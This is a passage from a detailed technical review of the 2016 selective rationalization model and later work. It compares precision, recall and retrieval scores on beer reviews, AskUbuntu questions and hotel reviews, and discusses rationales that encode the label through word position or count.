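Both sides of the identity equal the share of the review that is both selected and annotated (10% in the example). Two later papers report every quantity in the identity except the annotated share, which can be calculated from the other three. The figures in *Breaking Free from MMI* imply annotated shares of about 18.5% for appearance and 15.7% for smell, and those in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* imply about 12.4% for palate. These are estimates because the identity is exact only for totals over all the reviews.

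### The 2016 results

Lei and colleagues trained a separate model for each aspect, using the subsets of reviews with weakly correlated ratings. They reported these precisions:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention model | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Independent generator | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Recurrent generator | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
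| Words selected | 13–14% | 7% | 7% |

Precision can only be compared fairly at similar selection rates, because a model that selects very few words can keep only its most confident predictions. Lei and colleagues matched the rates by tuning λ₁ for the generators and limiting the baselines to about the same amounts of text. The SVM selected single words or pairs of neighbouring words from the review in descending order of weight, and the attention model selected the words with the largest attention weights. Lei and colleagues chose the best training epoch for the generators by the value of the objective on the development set, without using the sentence labels.

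In a 145-word review, 7% is about 10 words. The recurrent generator therefore selected about one word from the wrong sentences in every two reviews for smell, and about two words per review for palate.

The SVM's precision was about twice that of random selection for appearance and palate, but only about 1.4 times for smell. A likely reason is that the SVM has a single weight for each word or word pair, wherever it occurs. If "lovely" has a high weight, the SVM selects it as readily from a sentence about taste as from one about the aspect being predicted. The generator's probability for "lovely", however, depends on the words around it.

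The attention model also uses context, and its deficit is harder to interpret. Its precision was lower than the recurrent generator's by 15.7 points for appearance, 6.7 for smell and 14.9 for palate. Lei and colleagues take this as a sign that modelling the rationale as an explicit selection helps. But the generator was also trained with a contiguity penalty, which suits a test based on whole sentences. Once it has found one reliable word about smell, it can fill the rest of its selection with neighbours from the same sentence. The attention model has to find ten separate words with large weights, and the tenth may be a poor choice. Rewarding the attention model for contiguous words too would show how much of the gap comes from the penalty.

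The recurrent generator was more precise than the independent one on every aspect, but only by 0.9 to 1.5 points. Both generators had their lowest precision on palate, which has the fewest annotated words and so is the easiest to miss. Palate was also where the recurrent generator improved most on random selection, with about 6.5 times the precision, compared with 5.2 times for appearance.

### Selections that score 100%

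In the invented review, a mask that keeps only "of" and "and" from the second sentence has a precision of 100%, although nobody could guess the smell rating from these words. The prediction error should normally discourage such a mask during training, but it can fail to do so if the choice of function words itself signals the label. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* gives an admittedly cherry-picked example in which the 2016 design correctly predicted a negative smell label after selecting only a hyphen. If that hyphen was the one in the annotated passage, "s - stale cereal grains dominate", the model's precision was 100%.

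A mask that keeps "caramel" and "toast" also scores 100%, though these words describe the smell but not whether the reviewer liked it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports a similar problem when the 2016 design was trained on passages that discuss only appearance. The model tended to select colour words. From one positive passage it took "dark-brown/black color" and left out the "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Its accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that used the whole passage. In an ordinary review, the colour words would be in the appearance sentence and count as correct.

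A mask can also include one relevant word and miss the rest. Suppose the second sentence were "Lovely smell of caramel and toast, but faint and gone within a minute." Selecting only "lovely" would still give a precision of 100%, although the rationale would leave out the complaint. Recall would be low, since the model selected one word out of thirteen, but recall counts "of" as much as "faint".

Precision therefore mainly measures whether the model has found the right topic. Lei and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that the annotations cover sentences while their model selects words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds that the beer reviews make the task relatively easy, because a single sentence with a clear opinion often covers the whole aspect. A generator can find that sentence from its topic words, and the sentence usually contains enough information to predict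 the label.

The topic is even easier to find in reviews with headings. A short program that selects the ten words after the smell heading "s:" would probably get very high precision on those reviews without predicting any ratings.

Precision measures plausibility rather than faithfulness because it compares the model's selection with what people consider relevant. The calculation uses only the mask and the sentence labels, so replacing the trained encoder with a random number generator would make the predictions worthless but leave the precision unchanged. Conversely, if an encoder had learned to predict smell from words about taste, the rationale "sour" would correctly show what the encoder used, but its precision would be zero.

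### How much of the relevant text the models found

Lei and colleagues did not report recall, but the identity above gives an estimate. At their selection rates, the recurrent generator must have selected about 73% of the annotated words for appearance, 42% for smell and 45% for palate. For smell, it selected only 7% of the words in the text, so even a perfect selection of that size could have covered only about 45% of the annotated words.

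The 2016 design only requires a rationale to be sufficient, so low recall is not necessarily a fault. Still, high precision is easier to achieve when the model selects little text than when it selects most of the relevant text.

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the 2016 design had a precision of 86.14% on the two-class appearance task when it selected 10% of the words, and a recall of 79.98% when it selected 20%. About 18% of the words were annotated, which implies a recall of roughly 48% at the lower rate and a precision of roughly 72% at the higher one. Doubling the selection therefore raised recall by about 32 points and lowered precision by about 14.

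*Breaking Free from MMI* suggests why a generator may stop before it has found all the relevant words. The researchers trained the 2016 design on smell labels, then fed its predictor the annotated passages with some of the words replaced by random words from elsewhere in the review. Restoring the original words lowered the prediction loss quickly at first, but after about 60% of them were back, each further word lowered it much less. Selecting the rest of a passage therefore does little to reduce the prediction loss a generator is trained on, even before the sparsity penalty for selecting more words is added.

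### Reimplementations and random selection

Two other groups rebuilt the 2016 design and measured its precision. For appearance, the results were:

| Version | Words selected | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, recurrent generator | 14% | 96.3% |
| Bastings and colleagues | 13% | 94.8% |
| *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, star ratings | 10% | 90.1% |
| *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, two classes | 10% | 86.14% |
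| *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, random words | 10% | 17.75% |

Bastings and colleagues also got 95.1% for smell and 80.5% for palate, both with 7% of the words selected. These figures are almost identical to the original ones, which is good evidence that the 2016 results are reproducible, although Bastings and colleagues reused the 2016 settings and the data Lei had put online. Their score for appearance is 1.5 points lower, which could easily be chance. Neither group reported how much its scores varied across repeated runs.

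Their differentiable mask was more precise at the same selection rates, with 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. Precision for palate rose by more than nine points, so the score of about 80% was not a limit set by the data or annotations.

The lower figures in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* have several possible causes. It used LSTMs with 400 states instead of recurrent convolutional units with 200, and it applied penalties only when a selection exceeded a set number of words or switches. The different selection rate is unlikely to explain the drop, because selecting fewer words should make high precision easier. No experiment changes these features one at a time, so the drop from 96.3% to 90.1% remains unexplained.

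The paper attributes the further drop to 86.14% to the coarser labels. This seems plausible because a general tone of approval is often enough to tell a good rating from a bad one. However, the difference is only four points, and the paper does not report how much the scores vary between runs.

Random selection is the baseline for these figures. Its precision of 17.75% is close to the annotated share of about 18%, as expected. A classifier trained on randomly selected words reached an accuracy of 65.7%, compared with 82.05% for the 2016 design and 87.59% for a classifier that used the full reviews. A random tenth of a review therefore carries some information about the label, but the generator's selection is much more informative for the classifier and matches the annotations much better.

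### Annotations at the level of words

A stricter test would compare the selected words with words that people had highlighted. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* describes such annotations for beer reviews. Five students annotated 200 reviews for each aspect, half of them positive and half negative. They highlighted short, coherent passages that were sufficient to support the label, which is close to the 2016 definition of a rationale. They could also correct a label they thought was wrong.

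| Aspect | Words per review | Highlighted words | Highlighted share | Estimated share in annotated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 125.4 | 21.4 | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| Smell | 126.3 | 17.6 | 13.9% | 15.7% |
| Palate | 133.5 | 13.0 | 9.7% | 12.4% |

The students could highlight single words, but they marked nearly as much text as the sentence annotations cover. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different reviews, though it suggests that people asked for a short, sufficient rationale tend to mark most of the relevant sentence. If so, sentence labels approximate human rationales better than they first appear to, and highlights like these would not solve the problem of function words, since "of" in "lovely smell of caramel" would usually lie inside the highlighted phrase.

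For smell, Lei and colleagues' model selected about 10 words per review, while the students selected 17.6. For appearance, they selected similar amounts.

The paper used the students' highlights to help train classifiers with only 200 labelled reviews. Unlike the 2016 sentence labels, the highlights were not used to score the 2016 design. Disagreement between annotators would limit any model's score against such highlights. Later evaluations on beer reviews have mostly kept the sentence labels.

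### Beer scores in 2025

*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) still uses precision, which it calls the key metric in work on rationales. Like the 2016 paper, it uses the appearance, smell and palate aspects. It uses the annotated reviews only for testing, not for tuning its settings.

Other papers report precision, recall and F1 together. *Breaking Free from MMI* adjusts its sparsity penalty so that each model selects about 15% of the words, because the annotated share in its datasets is around 10% to 20%. This prevents a model from scoring well by selecting only a few high-confidence words. The table gives the 2016 design's scores on appearance from this paper and from *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023). Both papers use two classes, and all scores are percentages.

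| Networks and source | Words selected | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, *Breaking Free from MMI* | 14.7 | 75.0 | 59.7 | 66.5 | 78.2 |
| Recurrent, *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment* | one sentence | 83.9 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.7 |
| Recurrent, *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment* | 11.9 | 72.0 | 46.1 | 56.2 | not given |
| BERT, *Breaking Free from MMI* | 10.0 | 40.0 | 20.3 | 25.2 | 91.5 |
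| BERT, *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment* | 15.8 | 22.1 | 19.1 | 20.5 | 92.1 |

In the 2025 paper's table for recurrent networks, the 2016 design ranks third of five methods by F1 for both appearance and smell. The paper's own method ranks first, with 72.7 for appearance and 68.7 for smell. It keeps the two networks of the 2016 design but changes the generator's reward. The generator is trained to increase the norm, or vector length, of the predictor's internal representation of the rationale, rather than to lower the prediction loss. The paper's reasoning is that inputs with features the network has learned produce larger norms than unfamiliar ones. In the test with partly replaced passages, the norm kept rising as the last original words were restored. Combining this reward with the usual prediction loss raised F1 to 75.2 for appearance and 71.3 for smell.

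For smell, the new method's lead of 2.9 points over the 2016 design is weak evidence of higher precision. The 2016 design averaged 65.8 over five runs with a standard deviation of 10.4, so its average over another five runs could easily differ by that much. The new method's standard deviation was only 1.1, which suggests that its advantage is more in consistency than in average precision.

The 2016 design does much worse with BERT. In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, its precision is 22.1%, barely above what random selection would give, although its accuracy is 92.1%. Precision is this low even though the paper chose the best results of its reimplemented baselines by their F1 on the test set. The paper suggests that a powerful pretrained model can pick up very small irregularities in the selected words, so the generator is rewarded for selecting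 words that have little to do with the beer's appearance.

The same setting gives newer methods more room to improve on the 2016 design. With BERT and about 10% of the words selected, the method from *Breaking Free from MMI* reached an F1 of 49.9 for appearance and 57.6 for smell, compared with 25.2 and 32.0 for the 2016 design. But the paper copied the 2016 design's scores from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* instead of rerunning the design. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also takes comparison scores from that source, and runs its own tests on the original reviews with correlated ratings. As with the earlier comparisons on correlated reviews, the size of the lead may therefore depend on copied scores.

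F1 scores from different tables are hard to compare even when the data are the same. For the single-sentence selection, a precision of 83.9 and a recall of 71.2 would give an F1 of 77.0, but the table has 72.8. The authors probably calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the scores. In the 2025 table, the F1 for appearance matches the value calculated from the average precision and recall.

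The selection rate has a larger effect. The estimated recalls give the original 2016 results F1 scores of about 83 for appearance, 59 for smell and 58 for palate. The 2016 smell model would thus rank below its 2025 reimplementation, which has an F1 of 65.8, because it selected less than half as many words, even though its precision was 95.1% against the reimplementation's 67.0%. For appearance, where the selection rates were nearly equal, the estimate of 83 is higher than any F1 in the 2025 table. This doesn't show that the older model is better, because Lei and colleagues trained it on star ratings, with reviews chosen to make the right words easier to find.

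## Question retrieval and hotel reviews

The beer reviews have sentence labels that show where a rationale should come from. Lei and colleagues had no such labels in their second experiment, so they judged the selected words by how well a search system worked with them. They used questions from AskUbuntu, the Ubuntu users' forum, where people often ask questions that someone has already asked in other words. The system's task is to find those earlier questions.

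The collection has about 167,000 questions, each with a title and a body, and 16,000 pairs that users marked as similar. As before, the encoder receives only the words that the generator selects. It turns each question's selected words into a vector, and the system compares two questions by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The training loss for a question is zero once its cosine with its marked partner exceeds its cosine with each of the randomly chosen other questions by a set margin.

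For development and testing, the system ranks 20 candidate questions for each of 400 queries. Human annotators marked which of these 8,000 pairs are similar.

### Mean average precision

A good ranking puts the similar questions near the top. To score the ranking for one query, go down the list and stop at each similar question. At each stop, divide the number of similar questions so far by the number of questions so far. The average of these fractions is the query's average precision. (This precision counts whole questions, whereas precision on the beer reviews counts words.)

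Suppose a query has five candidate questions, two of which are similar to it. If the similar questions rank first and fourth, the precision at those ranks is 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. If the two similar questions for another query rank second and fifth, the precision at those ranks is 1/2 and 2/5, and the average precision is 0.45. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of these averages over all queries, here 0.60, or 60%.

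### The AskUbuntu results

Lei and colleagues report two runs for each generator. The longer selections come from the settings with the highest development score, and the shorter ones contain about 10% of the text, or seven words.

| Text for the encoder | Share of words | MAP, development | MAP, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 10.1% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Body | 89.9% | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| Independent generator, short | 9.7% | 55.7 | 53.6 |
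| Independent generator, long | 19.7% | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Recurrent generator, short | 11.6% | 56.1 | 54.6 |
| Recurrent generator, long | 32.8% | 56.5 | 55.6 |

The 2016 paper reports that the rationales reach a MAP of up to 56.5%, close to that of the titles, but this is a development score. On the test queries, the best run reached 55.6%, which is 4.4 points below the titles and closes 37% of the gap between bodies and titles. The paper also reports that the models outperform the full bodies, which is true of three of the four runs on the test queries. The fourth, the independent generator's longer selection, scored 0.4 points lower than the bodies.

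These differences are small for a test of this size. If half of the 400 queries were used for testing and the average precision of a single query had a standard deviation of 30 points, the MAP would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. Comparing two systems on the same queries removes some of that noise, but a lead of 0.6 or 1.6 points could be due to chance. The development and test results also differ. The titles led the bodies by 2.3 points in development and by 7.0 in testing, and the independent generator's longer selection scored higher than its shorter one only in development. Since the longer runs had the best development scores among up to 24 combinations of settings, those scores are probably a little too high.

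Lei and colleagues call the title score an upper bound because titles are short, informative summaries. But they point out that some rationales contain error messages, which are typically missing from titles and very useful for finding similar questions. A title with an error message might therefore score higher than the title alone.

The paper also reports that the model does not always select words from the title, which suggests that the generator's input includes the title. If so, the comparison with the bodies is a little unfair, because the generator could use title words that the body lacks. A rule that always selected the title would also have scored 60.0, higher than any of the trained generators, with selections about as long as the short rationales. The paper gives no score for the title and body together, so it is hard to say how much of the whole question's retrieval quality the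 selection keeps.

The generator did not simply learn to select titles, possibly because training compares each marked pair with random questions. A word or two about file formats may be enough to tell a question about converting packages from a random one about sound cards. If the 20 test candidates resemble the query more closely, telling them apart would take more detail than training encourages the generator to select.

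### What retrieval can show about a rationale

The retrieval score measures how useful the selected words are, regardless of which words they are, unlike precision on the beer reviews. The result is decent evidence that about seven words can contain most of what the system needs from a question of about 70 words. It also suggests that some of the remaining text makes retrieval worse, which is plausible for forum posts with long, irrelevant details.

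Better retrieval supports the reading of sufficiency in which the selected words should lead to a correct prediction. It does not fit the 2016 definition, which requires nearly the same prediction as the full text. A rationale that produced exactly the same vector as the full question would give the same ranking and the same MAP, so a higher MAP means that at least some rankings have changed.

The rationale isn't well suited to explaining why the system matched two particular questions, because the generator selects words from each question without access to the other. One example in the paper is a question about how to mount a hibernated Windows 8 partition. Its rationale would be the same whether the system matched it to a question about hibernation or to one about mounting disks. Each rationale summarizes only its own question, so the user still has to work out what the two summaries have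 in common.

An odd word can also raise the MAP if it tends to occur in similar questions, whether or not a reader would see why it matters.

### Where the hotel reviews came from

Many later papers test the 2016 design on hotel reviews as well as beer reviews, although the 2016 paper contains no hotel reviews. The hotel reviews come from a TripAdvisor collection that Wang, Lu and Zhai used in a 2010 paper on inferring ratings of separate aspects. The aspects are usually location, service and cleanliness. Ratings above three stars count as positive and ratings below three as negative.

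The human rationales date from 2018, when *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* tried to train hotel classifiers from very few labels. The paper learned from beer reviews how to turn a rationale into attention weights, then applied this to hotel reviews. It used the 2016 design only to generate the beer rationales. The five students who highlighted beer reviews also highlighted 200 hotel reviews per aspect.

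The approach worked well. A classifier without rationales needed 800 labelled reviews to match its accuracy on location, 1,900 on service and 3,100 on cleanliness. This is indirect evidence that the machine-made beer rationales were good enough to learn from, but the method also benefited from beer labels and unlabelled hotel reviews.

### The first hotel scores

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) seem to have been the first to run the 2016 design on the hotel reviews. They used it as a baseline for their own model, which selects separate evidence for each possible label. They used the students' highlights, which had been training data in 2018, for testing.

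Unlike the original, Chang and colleagues' version of the design uses LSTMs with 100 states, independent selection and a straight-through gradient estimator, and it penalizes the distance from a target selection rate. They tried five values for each setting and reported the best test result with a selection rate within two points of 10%, because 200 annotated reviews were too few to set some aside for tuning. The scores are therefore somewhat optimistic for both the baseline and their own model.

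The table shows these scores next to those in two papers from 2025. All values are percentages.

| Source and aspect | Words selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, location | 10.9 | 43.3 | 55.5 | 48.6 |
| Chang and colleagues, service | 11.0 | 40.0 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Chang and colleagues, cleanliness | 10.6 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 33.0 |
| Liu and colleagues (2025), location | 8.8 | 46.2 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
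| Liu and colleagues (2025), service | 11.0 | 34.2 | 32.9 | 33.5 |
| Liu and colleagues (2025), cleanliness | 10.5 | 29.1 | 34.6 | 31.6 |
| *Breaking Free from MMI*, service | 15.3 | 41.0 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| *Breaking Free from MMI*, cleanliness | 15.3 | 28.1 | 48.7 | 35.6 |

Only the last two rows are new runs from 2025, each an average over five random seeds. In their paper on adding an attacker, Liu and colleagues copied the baseline's hotel scores from a 2022 paper by Liu and others. *Breaking Free from MMI* leaves out location.

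For service, F1 rises from 33.5 in the copied baseline to 47.1 with the attacker. But *Breaking Free from MMI* ran both versions itself, with about 15% of the words selected, and got 46.8 without the attacker and 47.1 with it. For cleanliness, it got 35.6 without the attacker and 36.5 with it. The selection rates differ between the two papers, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the apparent gain on service may come from a weak baseline.

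### Smaller targets in hotel reviews

Chang and colleagues also ran the 2016 design on beer reviews, with similar selection rates and the same kind of network. F1 was 56.2 for appearance, 57.3 for smell and 47.5 for palate. Two of the three hotel aspects scored lower than any beer aspect.

Part of the reason is that hotel reviews contain less relevant text. On average, the students highlighted 13.4 of 157.1 words for location, 13.2 of 149.4 for cleanliness and 17.5 of 154.5 for service, so random selection would have a precision of about 9% to 11%. The next table compares precision with the annotated share of the text, calculated from the selection rate, precision and recall.

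| Aspect | Annotated share | Precision | Precision ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel location | 8.5% | 43.3% | 5.1 |
| Hotel service | 11.5% | 40.0% | 3.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 9.0% | 30.5% | 3.4 |
| Beer appearance | 18.6% | 72.0% | 3.9 |
| Beer smell | 15.6% | 70.5% | 4.5 |
| Beer palate | 12.4% | 53.1% | 4.3 |

By this measure, the model improved on random selection more for hotel location than for any beer aspect. Service and cleanliness still rank lowest, but they are much closer to the beer aspects than they are in raw precision. The ratio slightly favors hotels because a smaller target leaves more room for improvement. A perfect selection could reach a ratio of over 11 for location but only about 5 for appearance.

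The selection rate can also limit the score. If the highlights cover 8.8% of a review and the model selects 15.3%, its precision can't exceed 58% and its F1 can't exceed 73%. This limit partly explains the low F1 for cleanliness in *Breaking Free from MMI*.

The annotations also differ in that the beer labels cover every sentence about an aspect, whereas the students highlighted passages sufficient to support the hotel's rating. If a reviewer writes "spotless room" at the start and "the bathroom sparkled" at the end, a student might highlight only the first phrase. A model that selected the second would then lose precision, even though that phrase also supports the rating. This difference probably explains only part of the gap, because the students' highlights in beer reviews were nearly as long as the annotated sentences.

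### Hotel labels that other words can predict

Lei and colleagues filtered the beer reviews to weaken the correlations between ratings. Neither *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* nor Chang and colleagues describe a similar filter for the hotel reviews. If complaints about dirty rooms and rude staff tend to appear together, a generator trained on cleanliness may select either kind of complaint.

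*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* analyses this mistake in a simplified model. The right words agree with the label 90% of the time and the wrong words 85% of the time, and the selector chooses whichever agree more often in 35 observations. It would choose the wrong words roughly a quarter of the time, but the error rate would approach zero with more observations. However, a shortage of reviews is unlikely to be the cause in the 2019 experiments, because cleanliness had the lowest F1 even though its training set had about 150,000 reviews, ten times as many as the one for location. The selector may instead settle on the wrong words early in training, as it can with beer reviews.

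*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* adds altered copies of the reviews, with the opposite label, to the training data. This weakens the link between the wrong words and the label. The paper reports better results than its baselines in every experiment, including those on TripAdvisor reviews, which fits the idea that correlations between aspects are part of the problem.

Correlation may also explain why location scores highest. A badly run hotel can be next to the station, so complaints about service or dirt may be a poor guide to its location. Titov and McDonald's 2008 model also found location sentences more easily than service sentences. None of these papers gives the correlations between the hotel ratings, so this explanation is a guess.

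The prediction accuracies are consistent with this. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, the 2016 design reached 96.5% accuracy for service and 97.2% for cleanliness, compared with 78.2% for beer appearance and 81.7% for smell. Yet 59% of the words it selected for service and 72% of those for cleanliness lay outside the highlights. A general remark such as "awful hotel" may often be enough to predict the label. But the accuracies don't prove that the predictor relied on such remarks, because the model also selected about half of the highlighted words.

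### Giving the predictor the full review

*Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* trained the 2016 design on hotel reviews as usual, then gave the predictor complete reviews instead of selected words. The predictor recognized 66.4% of the positive reviews for location but only 1.0% for service. For cleanliness, it classified every review as negative. The paper concludes that the predictor may have learned peculiarities of the selections that have little to do with the reviews' meaning.

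A simpler explanation is that full reviews differ from the predictor's training inputs, but training only on short selections doesn't make the failure inevitable. The paper's own method also trains its predictor only on selections, with a second, frozen predictor checking them, and that model handled full reviews well in most cases. In five differently tuned runs of the 2016 design on service, higher accuracy on full reviews also went with higher F1, though five runs are not many.

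Better training brings the selected words closer to the human highlights, but scores are still lower for hotel reviews than for beer reviews. The paper's method raised F1 on hotel reviews to 56.0 for location, 48.4 for service and 39.5 for cleanliness. With about the same share of words selected, it reached 71.7 for beer appearance, 68.5 for smell and 58.2 for palate. Since this difference remains with a method that handles full reviews much better, a good part of it probably comes from the reviews and their annotations.

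## Whether a prediction made from the rationale alone is explained by it

The argument for trusting a rationale is that the encoder receives only the selected words, so its output can depend only on them, and therefore those words explain the prediction. Liu and colleagues call the benefit "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that researchers generally accept a selection as faithful if it is provably the predictor's only input.

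By construction, the encoder predicts from only the selected words, apart from some information about position and length if zeros replace the others. But the whole model computes enc(gen(x)), and the generator reads every word of x, so an unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which words are selected. Whether the selected words explain the prediction therefore depends on how the generator chose them.

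### A code for the label

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* illustrates the problem with a toy example. The task has two labels, and the full text always determines the right one. The generator selects only the first word of the text for one label and only the last word for the other. The predictor (the encoder under its later name) can then ignore what the word means and check which end of the text it comes from. Applied to two invented reviews of a beer's smell, the code gives:

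| Review | Mask | Selected word | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| bottle smells awful today | 1 0 0 0 | bottle | negative |
| bottle smells lovely today | 0 0 0 1 | today | positive |

The reviews differ in a single word, which reverses the prediction even though neither mask selects it. The predictor uses only "bottle" or "today", but a reader cannot tell from either word why the model predicts a bad or good smell.

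The paper calls this failure degeneration. The choice of words signals the label, although the words don't justify it. The selections are short, gapless and sufficient for the prediction, so they meet the formal conditions set in 2016. They even incur a lower penalty than a sensible rationale. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 2λ₁, a single word at either end of the text adds 0.0009 to the penalty, while "smells lovely" adds 0.0018. If the prediction error is the same, the training objective favors these selections.

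This code works best if zeros replace the unselected words, because they preserve the selected word's position. If the model skips unselected words instead, the predictor has to recognize "bottle" as a typical first word, which fails when reviews begin in many different ways. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a code that works even when unselected words are skipped. The generator selects the first word for a positive label and the first two words for a negative one, so the predictor only has to count the selected words.

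The generator can use such a code only if it can work out the label. The 2016 design allows this, since the generator reads the full text and has about as many parameters as the encoder. However, the two networks must also learn the same code during training, and they won't necessarily do so.

### A degenerate beer rationale

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* suggests that degeneration may explain why the 2016 design tends to select color words in passages about a beer's appearance. One negative passage calls the beer "really cloudy" with "lots of sediment" and a "washed out yellow color", and ends with "no head, no lacing". The 2016 design selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", and "no" twice, while the paper's own model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

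In the suspected code, some color words stand for positive labels and others for negative ones. The rationale above is at best a weak example of this, since "really cloudy" is an actual complaint. Color could also be real evidence if drinkers prefer the look of dark beers.

The model's accuracy also doesn't establish whether the rationale explains the prediction. Accuracy is about six points lower than with the full passages, which the paper attributes to a code that fails to generalize beyond the training data. But a generator that inferred the label from the full passage and reliably encoded it in the rationale should have come closer to full-passage accuracy. The generator may instead have selected poor evidence.

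Liu and colleagues give a starker example, which they describe as cherry-picked. For a beer with a positive appearance label, the 2016 design selected only a single full stop and predicted the label correctly. A full stop expresses no opinion about a beer, so the information must have come from the generator's choice, unless the prediction was a lucky guess.

### Comprehensiveness and the third network

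In all these cases, the real evidence stays among the unselected words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore turns comprehensiveness into a formal condition. Write r for the rationale, rᶜ for the unselected words and H(y | r) for the entropy of the label given the rationale, which measures how uncertain the label remains once r is known. The condition is

H(y | rᶜ) ≥ H(y | r) + h

where h is a positive constant. The label must be more uncertain given the unselected words than given the rationale, by at least h.

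Suppose the two labels are equally common, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit before anyone reads the review. If the generator selects "today" from the positive review, the label is certain given either the rationale or the remaining words, "bottle smells lovely". Both entropies are 0, so the condition fails for any positive h. If the generator selects "lovely" instead, the remaining words, "bottle smells today", leave the label uncertain, and the condition can hold.

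To enforce the condition, the paper adds a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the unselected words. The generator receives an additional loss

max(Lₚ − L꜀ + h, 0)

where Lₚ is the prediction loss from the rationale and L꜀ the loss from the unselected words. If Lₚ is 0.1, L꜀ is 0.2 and h is 0.5, the additional loss is 0.4. If the generator moves enough evidence into the rationale to raise L꜀ to 0.9, the additional loss falls to zero. The generator thus cooperates with the predictor and competes with the complement predictor. (In the actual training, the paper replaced the two prediction losses with accuracies, to keep the rewards bounded.)

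On full beer reviews with 20% of the words selected, the third network raised recall of the annotated words from 79.98% to 85.16%. Accuracy rose only from 83.88% to 84.25%. With 10% selected, precision also stayed about the same.

The passages about appearance are a harder test, because the generator can't succeed just by finding the right topic. The models selected an average of eight words from these passages, in about four pieces. For the models without a third network, a separate classifier was trained on the unselected words afterwards, so it had no influence on the selection.

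| Model | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage selected | 87.1% | 51.3% |
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 2016 design with third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Generator given a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Generator given a predicted label, with third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The third network lowered the accuracy from the unselected words by only 1.4 points, to 73.2%, which is still far above the 51.3% that a classifier reaches with no words to read. Eight words may be too few to contain all the evidence in a passage, in which case no generator could satisfy the condition under that limit.

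The table also gives some evidence that the 2016 design was not relying entirely on a code. Accuracy from the words it left unselected was 8.5 points lower than accuracy from the words left after random selection. If the generator had selected only uninformative words, accuracy should have been at least as high as after random selection, so it must have selected a fair amount of real evidence.

The study comes closest to deliberately testing for codes with the models whose generator receives a predicted label. In these models, a separate classifier predicts the label from the full text and passes it to the generator. Without the third network, eight selected words gave nearly the same accuracy as the full passage, while the unselected words gave 85.8%, more than the words left over after random selection. On full reviews with 20% selected, this model had an accuracy of 87.5% but a recall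 of only 59.63%. The generator apparently does learn to pass the label on through its choice of words. Adding the third network removed most of this effect.

The paper also tested the models on AskUbuntu questions, using only the question bodies and selecting 20% of the words. With the 2016 design, the selected words gave a mean average precision of 43.64%, and the unselected words gave 47.84%. With the third network, the selected words gave 48.58% and the unselected words 46.13%. The paper classified pairs of questions instead of training a ranking model and left out a pretraining step, so it didn't replicate the 2016 retrieval experiment. The 2016 design's result still shows that a selection can discard more useful information than it keeps, although the unselected text was four times as long.

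In all these comparisons, the unselected words also reveal the mask, because the paper's formula sets selected words to zero in the complement predictor's input. If the positions of these zeros signal the label, the complement predictor can use them. This makes it a stronger safeguard against codes based on position, but it also means that an accuracy of 74.6% doesn't necessarily come from evidence in the remaining words.

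### What people could tell from the unselected words

People are less likely than a trained network to infer the label from the pattern of missing words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* replaced the rationale words with asterisks and asked two evaluators to guess the sentiment from the rest. The evaluators were not among the paper's authors and didn't know which model had made each selection. After each guess, they said whether the text had given them enough information. The guess came first because evaluators who could immediately answer "unknown" might have done so to save time.

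| | 2016 design | Three-network model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Texts judged insufficient | 43.5% | 54.0% |
| Correct guesses on the other texts | 69.0% | 66.3% |

The three-network model left less for the evaluators to use, and the difference in how many texts they judged insufficient was statistically significant. But its generator also received a predicted label, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the third network. The judgments were also somewhat subjective, since the evaluators agreed on only 76% of a subset of 50 texts.

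Human evaluators guessed less accurately from the unselected words than the trained networks did, by about 11 points for the 2016 design and about 16 points for the three-network model. The networks may have picked up subtle wording or used the gaps left by the removed words. Either way, the evaluators' accuracy is probably the better measure of how much ordinary evidence the rationales left out.

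### Whether star ratings discourage codes

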